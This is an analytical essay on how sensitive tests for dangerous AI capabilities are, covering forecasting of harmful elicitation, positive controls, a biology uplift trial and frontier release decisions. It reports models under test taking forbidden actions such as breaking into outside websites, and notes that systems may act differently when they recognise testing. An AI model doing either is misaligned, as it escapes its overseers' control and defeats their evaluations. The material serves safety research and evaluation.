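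Jones and colleagues checked the method against larger sets of prompts, up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a system look safer than it is.

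The researchers mostly tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, a convenient substitute for the many ways a model could reveal the same information. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when attackers change their prompts after the old ones fail. The method is therefore more useful for estimating how often a known kind of failure will occur at scale than for showing that a determined attacker will get nothing.

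### Elicitation and positive controls

The sensitivity of a capability test can change greatly while the system stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test of whether AI systems could exploit buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. Another team then gave it better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools and work in steps. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

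A positive control, here a reference model that the testers know has the capability, can reveal this kind of weakness. Kaur argues that testers also need to know how often the procedure wrongly reports danger in an acceptable system. If S is the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate, one clean result multiplies the odds of danger by

(1 − S) ÷ (1 − F).

If a test detects 90% of dangerous systems (S) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (F), a clean result cuts the odds that a system is dangerous to a ninth, and three independent clean results cut them to 1/729. If S is still 90% but F is 85%, each clean result cuts the odds by only a third, and five independent ones leave them at 13% of their original value. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety when the test flags almost every system.

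An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert who has not seen the earlier results. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation, controls and baselines among the requirements for a valid assessment. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers elicit too little from their models and don't publish enough for outsiders to tell how much the developers have missed.

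Publishing the test's sensitivity would help, but the estimate would be imprecise. If a company had five reference models and detected the capability in all of them, the sensitivity could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. At that sensitivity, a clean result would cut the estimated odds of danger by only a little more than half. Repeating the test on the same five models would add little precision, because the repeats would not be independent.

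A capability may be easier to detect in a reference model than in the systems that matter, just as advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease. A model trained to display a capability openly may need little elicitation. AI systems may also perform differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so the sensitivity measured on a reference model may be higher than the test's sensitivity to the system under examination.

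### How far a system can pass a threshold unnoticed

Companies often define a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which they consider a system dangerous. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the chance that a company's tests will miss a system that has crossed such a threshold. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. Testers estimate how dangerous the system is from the most severe test it passes.

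Let y* be the threshold, y the system's true level, and r(u) the test sensitivity at level u, meaning the rate at which tests there reveal the ability. To derive the result, divide the distance between y* and y into many small slices. The tests in a slice of width du have a chance of r(u) × du of detecting the ability, so they miss it with probability 1 − r(u) × du. The testers overlook the crossing only if the tests in every slice miss, and multiplying all those probabilities together gives

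chance of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y.

If r is 1 everywhere and the system is 0.5 above the threshold, the chance of a miss is exp(−0.5), or 61%. For a 90% chance of detection, the system must be ln(10), or about 2.3, above the threshold. Doubling the test's sensitivity halves that distance to about 1.15. The units are arbitrary, but the distance would halve in any units.

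A company that wanted a 90% chance of noticing by the time the system became dangerous would have to set its warning threshold 2.3 below the level of real danger and maintain its tests across the whole range between the two. Tests below the warning threshold don't help detect that the system has crossed it, although they show how close the system is getting.

Bova and colleagues illustrate how missed detections depend on where tests are sensitive, using a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. If tests are equally sensitive at every level, even a weak programme has a less than 10% chance of missing a system that reaches 10. If sensitivity drops sharply above 6, that chance rises to 40%. A programme with four times the sensitivity below 6 still has about a 10% chance of missing the system. If the threshold is moved into the poorly tested region above 6, both programmes miss more than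 80% of crossings.

This is a good reason to build severe tests before any system can pass them. Companies may be tempted to concentrate on tests near the ability of current systems, because these give informative results straight away. If the next system is much more capable, its abilities may fall in a range that the companies have barely tested.

The numbers come from a theoretical model, and nobody has measured r for a real set of tests. The formula also treats misses at different levels as independent. If all the tests use the same poor scaffolding, they will tend to miss together, and the true chance of a miss will be higher than the formula gives. A single scale is also doubtful, because a system might be excellent at planning an experiment but poor at correcting one that has gone wrong.

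### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Testers cannot ask an amateur to build a biological weapon, so they use a proxy, a safer task that should be about as difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a much more realistic proxy. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

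An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

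Four people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

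After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight than a result from an analysis they had planned in advance.

The trial may have underestimated what the AI systems could contribute, because its result also depended on how well the participants used them. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, people who used the AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

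The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The AI systems date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. The interval in the biology trial runs up to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

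The trial had limited statistical power, meaning a limited chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A system that doubled the odds, raising success from 6.6% to 12%, would therefore go undetected in 64% of such trials.

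Uplift is how much an AI adds to what a person could already do with other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that trials of dangerous uplift should guard more against missing a real danger than against raising a false alarm, the reverse of the priority in most social science. They propose that researchers first choose the smallest effect that would worry them, then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

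The required size of a trial depends heavily on how large an increase it is meant to detect. With a 6.6% success rate in the comparison group, a trial needs about 44 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, with 95% power. It needs about 440 in each group to detect a doubling with the same power. The biology trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase, but it would have needed nearly six times as many people to detect a doubling.

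When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test. An ordinary test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no effect. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the smallest one of concern, and the system counts as safe only if the data contradict this. A small trial with a wide confidence interval therefore fails to show safety, though its result could seem reassuring under an ordinary test.

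In the biology trial, the interval is more useful than a finding of "no significant difference". For the core tasks, it lies entirely below 5, so the data exclude a fivefold increase but not a doubling. This is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 systems on these tasks, but somebody still has to decide whether a doubling would be dangerous.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to report results without the Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use. The two positions are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. The correction makes harm harder to find in a test for evidence of harm, but it makes safety harder to claim in a test for evidence of safety.

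A well-powered trial can still mislead if the task it tests is a poor proxy for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers check whether performance on one task predicts performance on similar tasks, and accept a proxy if it explains more than 25% of the variation. That threshold is low, since it could leave up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can safely check whether performance on the most dangerous task researchers are allowed to test predicts performance on building the weapon itself.

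### Whether tests can show that a system lacks a capability

In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that evaluations establish only a lower bound on what an AI system can do. A system may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompts or scaffolding, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best ones. Engineers may also improve a system after testing, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

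Barnett and Thiergart made a partial exception for misuse. Testers do not have to discover everything a system can do if they are better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. Testers may have more time, more expertise, and versions of the system without safety training. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model or the company publishes it. The exception does not cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

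*Safety Cases*, published earlier in 2024, argued more optimistically that tests can provide strong evidence of inability if the system falls far enough short of the dangerous level. GPT-2, an early language model, is for example so weak that no plausible improvement in scaffolding would make it catastrophic. But the paper rated this kind of argument weak for future systems, because a system that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. The two papers therefore disagree more about weak systems than about advanced ones.

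Knowledge of how a system works can sometimes replace testing. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that GPT-2 cannot process audio, which is clear from its design and training data. Better elicitation would not change that. But nobody can yet tell from a large model's design whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

Later work has tried to specify when testing is enough. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML 2026 paper, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when results on some tasks can guarantee performance on a whole family of tasks. They find that, for a system used in several environments, the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. This supports the common-sense view that a test in one setting is weak evidence about performance in a very different one. Their approach requires testers to define the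 family of tasks in advance.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability cannot prove that an AI system lacks it, but they go too far in saying that such failures provide no strong evidence. If a procedure finds the capability in 90% of comparable systems that have it, and never reports it in systems that don't, a clean result cuts the odds that the tested system has it tenfold. This figure applies only if the reference systems are comparable to the one being tested. For the most advanced system yet built they may not be, because every reference system comes from an older or weaker generation.

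Positive controls don't help with threat pathways that the testers haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that experts have missed. Testers can't calculate their coverage without knowing how many pathways exist, just as nuclear inspectors can't calculate theirs when there may be undeclared enrichment plants.

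## AI release decisions when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

An AI system often does too well on tests for its developer to call it harmless, even though nobody has shown that it could help cause a catastrophe. The developer still has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Several companies have published frameworks for making this decision.

### Capability thresholds and the burden of proof

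Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024) describes their general form in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If an AI model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. His candidates include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He looked for capabilities with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe costing over $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of causing one costing over $100 billion. He left out dangers that quick, cheap safeguards can remove, because a company can adopt those safeguards without waiting for a tripwire.

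An if-then commitment, which requires safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability, needs a rule for cases in which nobody knows whether the model has it. A company could add safeguards only when tests show the capability, or it could add them unless tests rule the capability out. The second rule is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. Anthropic adopted this stricter rule. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to strengthen a model's safeguards if the model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one.

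A company's rule for when to add safeguards implies a ratio between the losses from the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, and let R be the loss from releasing a dangerous model without the extra safeguards, divided by the loss from adding them needlessly. As with referring a baby for SCID, adding the safeguards has the lower expected loss when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + R). A company that waits until it is 95% sure of the danger is acting as if R were 1/19, which makes needless safeguards 19 times worse than a missed danger. If it instead adds safeguards unless it is 95% sure that the capability is absent, the implied R is 19. For a possible pandemic, even 19 is probably far too low. With an R of 1,000, the company should add the safeguards once p exceeds 0.1%.

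R also depends on the safeguard. A filter that blocks questions about weapons costs little, so a small probability of danger justifies it. Withholding a company's main product for a year costs much more and needs a higher probability, so a test result that justifies the filter may not justify withholding the product.

### Warning tests and limit evals

If a company sets its test's cut-off exactly at the level of ability it considers dangerous, and the test is as likely to score a system too high as too low, the test will miss half of the systems at that level. A warning test therefore needs a lower cut-off, and the company has to decide how much lower.

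Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. In October 2024, the company replaced this buffer with informal staff estimates of how further progress would change the test results. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict capabilities that precisely. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation methods.

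Most tests for dangerous AI capabilities in 2024 were far easier than the dangerous tasks themselves, so they were reassuring only as long as models failed them. In his paper, Karnofsky proposed that companies also define "limit evals", the hardest tests they could in principle run within a year or so. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon.

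Limit evals would help even if companies seldom ran them, because testers could use them to design tests that are easier to run. A model that fails a test of a skill needed to pass the limit eval should fail the limit eval too. This inference depends on the skill being necessary. For example, a model that cannot plan an experiment might still help a user who copies the plan from a published paper.

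A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but testers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Under his proposal, the company gives the model the benefit of the doubt only while harder tests remain.

Time is the main obstacle. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence about biology but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A limit eval may produce a reliable result about a model that the company has already replaced.

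### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

In the central test, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

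The online primer *Claude 4* reports a trial in which the group without Claude scored 25% ± 13 points and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13 points, a 2.53-fold improvement. Anthropic's cut-off was 2.8-fold. If the true scores could lie within those margins, the improvement could be from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. The trial therefore could not show whether the improvement with Opus 4 was above or below the cut-off.

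The comparison group scored 25%, so a 2.8-fold improvement would be a score of 70%. Opus 4 scored 63%. Suppose a system's score has a standard error of five points and the comparison group's score is exact. To flag 95% of systems whose true score is 70%, the test would need a cut-off 1.645 standard errors below 70%, at about 62%, and Opus 4 would have been flagged. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion less formally, judging the result close enough to the 2.8-fold threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

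The ratio is also an awkward measure because it depends on how well people do without the model. If the comparison group had scored 40%, a perfect score would have been only a 2.5-fold improvement, so no model could have reached the cut-off.

Other evidence was mixed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as finding "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". The model also could not consistently carry out tasks in computational biology, even with specialist tools.

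Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* asks how Anthropic got from such results to its decision. The results support Anthropic's claim that it could no longer rule out the danger as it had for every earlier model, though they would be poor support for the stronger claim that Opus 4 was dangerous. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company's Jared Kaplan was not certain the model posed a severe risk but would not rule it out.

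The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the model. The company reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further study showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

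The decision was good even if the danger was unlikely, because the safeguards imposed little burden. Anthropic had been developing them since at least October 2024 and expected them to add only moderate computing costs and to wrongly block some questions. At first, however, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

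### OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A system counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company tested the agent's knowledge of biology and its help with laboratory problems, and found no definitive evidence that it could help a novice to that degree. As a precaution, OpenAI still treated the agent as High. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added automatic monitors that were always on.

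In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and within a month it confirmed that the model had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, still called the evidence preliminary. The company strengthened its monitoring and security without waiting for a firmer answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

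After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra met the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

If OpenAI had waited for proof that the model was Critical, it would have handled it under weaker controls for more than three weeks. One case cannot show how often such doubts are justified, but it does show that the stricter rule can matter even if it prevents a delay of only a few weeks.

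Testers resolved the doubt about Astra quickly because they can have a model attack real software and see whether it succeeds. Biology allows no such direct test, so doubts about biological capabilities last much longer. Direct tests also carry risks. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, four developers have reported since July that models under test took unplanned or forbidden actions, including breaking into outside websites.

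### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets this threshold at the point where a model can replace the rare experts such a project would otherwise need. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if it didn't have the model.

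In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a CB-1 model. For a CB-2 model, it would have to extend those protections to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers.

The uncertainty is mostly about CB-2, a threshold whose definition covers the whole process of designing, making and releasing a new pathogen. Developers can test a model's knowledge, its plans, and its help with separate laboratory tasks, but they cannot ethically test whether a team could use it to complete the whole process. Because a finding that the model has reached the threshold needs evidence about every step, a single unproven step is enough for developers to find that it is below the threshold.

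Anthropic has partly made up for this by adding safeguards before it confirms a dangerous capability. In June it also placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but added safeguards against novel weapons anyway. That was sensible, though it means the formal threshold did not determine the company's decision. A better trigger would be something testers can measure, such as how much faster experts complete one difficult step with the model's help, or how often they have to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to specific safeguards at a specific result.

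Anthropic also writes the definitions it applies. It revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it announced its judgement on Mythos 5, and said the new wording tracked the threat better. It publishes such changes, so outsiders can compare the versions. There is no sign that it changed the wording to get a particular answer, but an independent body would be better placed to set the threshold than the company whose products depend on it.

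### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biological tests that the company could run quickly and easily. In its announcement of version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests were also too easy to support a strong argument that the risk was high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and applies the relevant safeguards as a precaution when a model is in it.

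This protects Anthropic's users and the public from Anthropic's own models, but it does much less to persuade anyone else. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would be a clear signal for other developers and governments to act, and it acknowledges that its uncertainty made its case weak.

Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work inside the company, which was similar to the argument its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

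Version 3 also changed the policy on pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

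The remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A model that reached CB-2 but could not automate AI research would trigger neither commitment.

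These conditions shift the burden of proof. Under the original policy, uncertainty about whether a model was safe could lead to a pause, but the new policy removes the obligation to pause when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the policy now states that it would strongly consider doing so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

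Anthropic's old commitment may have been weaker than it looked. Karnofsky, who was by then at Anthropic, points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He still expected the change to upset people who had taken the policy as binding.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible when several companies are closely matched, but each of them can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. As a check on this reasoning, the policy requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, to both approve any decision that relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk that others already create. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide. Outside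 review is compulsory only when the trust asks for it, or when the company's report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

Both companies have since held models back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, confirmed that the company was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

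A model without enough evidence does not advance, which puts more of the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access because it does not yet fully trust their behaviour. During training, isolation and monitoring provide most of the protection.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was initially set to last six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but chief executive Dario Amodei may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He denied that any known or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and planned to move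 more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

The pause shows a company can delay a model for safety despite strong competition, which weakens the argument that unilateral delay is unrealistic. But six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt, and Anthropic itself will judge whether its progress is satisfactory.

### Numbers in frameworks and laws

No major framework or law examined here sets a minimum sensitivity for dangerous-capability tests, a minimum share of threat pathways that they must cover, or a maximum probability of catastrophe. Several contain numbers, but those measure other things:

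| Number | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 6 in effective compute | Anthropic's policy of 2023, dropped in 2024 | Distance between the warning test and the danger level |
| 2.8-fold improvement | Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | How much the model helps people plan |
| Doubling of the pace of AI progress | Anthropic's current policy | Ability to automate AI research |
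| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | California's SB 53 | Size of a catastrophe |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws let developers choose their own tests and thresholds. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they deal with a risk that could kill more than 50 people, but it does not specify how improbable such an event must be.

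The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk levels, decide which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. These requirements are closer to a performance target than the American laws are, because they count uncertainty against the developer. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so a developer could comply with a narrow one if it justified the choice well.

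### The case for numerical limits, and the objection

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more direct approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, an AI system must not raise the yearly probability of a given disaster by more than a certain amount. Capability thresholds matter only because capabilities can lead to harm, so a company can use a risk threshold to set them in a principled way.

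Suppose that society will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 a year in the probability of a biological catastrophe. Suppose also that 100 groups a year attempt one, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The starting risk is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If AI multiplies every group's chance of success by u, the added risk is

0.001 × (u − 1),

which stays within the limit only if u is 1.1 or less. The 2.8-fold cut-off that Anthropic used for Opus 4 would exceed the limit 18 times over, if better plans translated into equally better chances of success.

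If only 10 groups try, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, the starting risk falls to 1 in 100,000, and AI could multiply that chance by 11 before reaching the same limit. A 2.8-fold increase would then be acceptable. Nobody knows which set of assumptions is nearer the truth, so the same principle can lead to a threshold of 1.1 or 11.

The main objection to numerical limits on risk is that AI developers cannot yet estimate the risk reliably. Aviation regulators can ask for evidence that a catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, because manufacturers have long records of how parts fail. AI developers have no such records for engineered pandemics, so a company could choose convenient assumptions and present the result as a measured risk. Koessler and her co-authors accept that risk estimates are still unreliable. They recommend that companies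 use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. In the longer run, they would prefer regulators to set the limits on risk.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change that chance. This is a good reason not to treat one forecast as settled. A limit on that chance is still useful, because developers can act to stay below it.

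The objection is also much weaker for test performance than for the probability of catastrophe. A company can count how many reference models with a known capability its tests detect, and how many of the threat pathways on its list they cover. It could promise to detect at least 90% of such models, or to test every listed pathway before release. Outsiders could check both figures and argue that 90% is too low, whereas they have little to dispute if the company promises only a "strong argument". Neither figure would account for pathways that nobody has thought of.

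OpenAI has suggested a numerical measure of capability instead. On 30 November it proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the closest available thing to an IQ score for a model, to be combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

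perplexity = exp(−average of ln(q)),

where q is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 10 equally likely words, and a lower score is better.

Measuring perplexity takes little compute, so a developer can track it throughout training and could use it to notice early that a model is becoming more capable in general. But it is a poor guide to any particular danger. For example, better scaffolding made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting security flaws without changing the model or its perplexity.

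## When partial coverage can justify a decision

None of these screens catches everything, and the people responsible for them have chosen their targets in very different ways.

| Hazard | Target | How it was set | Does the hazard react to the screen? | Can one miss cause a disaster? | What stands behind the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCID in newborns | 95% to 99% coverage in England; a cut-off but no minimum sensitivity | Missed cases weighed against false alarms | No | For one child | Diagnosis when the child falls ill |
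| Viruses in donated blood | No formal limit; British advisers compare their estimates with one in a million | A round benchmark, with each new test judged separately | No | For a few patients | Treatment, and virus removal from plasma products |
| Diversion of nuclear material | 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity | Experts' provisional guidelines, now applied state by state | Yes | Yes | Later inspections and pressure from other governments |
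| Asteroids | 90% of objects of at least 140 m | Estimated deaths and damage, then the cost of telescopes | No | Yes, for a city or region | Late warning and evacuation |
| Orders for dangerous DNA | None yet; NIST will choose a pass mark | Undecided | Yes | Possibly | Order records, and the skill needed to use the DNA |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | No minimum sensitivity or coverage | Burden of proof on the developer, in some companies | Attackers do, and a system may behave differently under test | Possibly | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring |

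### Five ways to set a target

A cost-based cut-off, as in newborn screening, makes the fullest use of the evidence. It combines the base rate, the test's error rates and the loss ratio to show how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. But it needs a long record of confirmed cases. Screening three million American babies found only 52 cases of SCID, barely enough for the calculation, and DNA suppliers have no confirmed cases.

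Nuclear inspectors can aim for a fixed detection probability without knowing the base rate, which is useful because nobody knows how many governments are planning to divert nuclear material. But the same 90% chance of detection can leave very different risks. If one state in 100 were diverting plutonium, about one in 1,000 would be doing so undetected, but if one in 10,000 were, only about one in 100,000 would be. The best argument for a fixed probability is deterrence, since a state that expects to be caught may not try.

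To use a residual-risk limit, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable after screening, then calculates what share of cases the screen must catch. If the limit is one in a million and the base rate is one in 100,000, the screen must catch 90% of cases. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it must catch 99.9%. Blood services can use this method because they count new infections among donors. Where nobody has measured the base rate, an organisation can claim to meet almost any limit by assuming the base rate is low.

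Completeness goals work for hazards that persist between searches, because each search adds to the last. But they are based on the number of objects rather than the harm those objects could cause, even though the few large asteroids still missing from the catalogue matter more than thousands of small ones.

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inadequate, but it doesn't set how much evidence is adequate. Two companies could therefore adopt the same rule and reach opposite decisions about the same AI system. The rule works better alongside a target detection probability. An organisation could publish this target even if it can't estimate a base rate, and commit to holding the system back if it can't show that its tests meet the target.

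### A rule for going ahead

A screen that has found nothing can justify going ahead if

q × L < B,

where q is the probability that the hazard is present despite the negative result, L is the loss if it is, and B is the benefit of going ahead compared with the best alternative. The screen does not have to be complete. Gaps in it matter because they raise q.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new product has a dangerous flaw. The tests have 90% coverage, meaning that there is a 90% chance that they examine the kind of flaw the product has. They also have 90% sensitivity and never raise a false alarm. They would catch a flaw 81% of the time and miss it 19% of the time, so after a clean result

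q = (0.01 × 0.19) ÷ (0.01 × 0.19 + 0.99) = 0.19%.

| Coverage | Sensitivity | Chance of missing a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Go ahead if the loss is less than |
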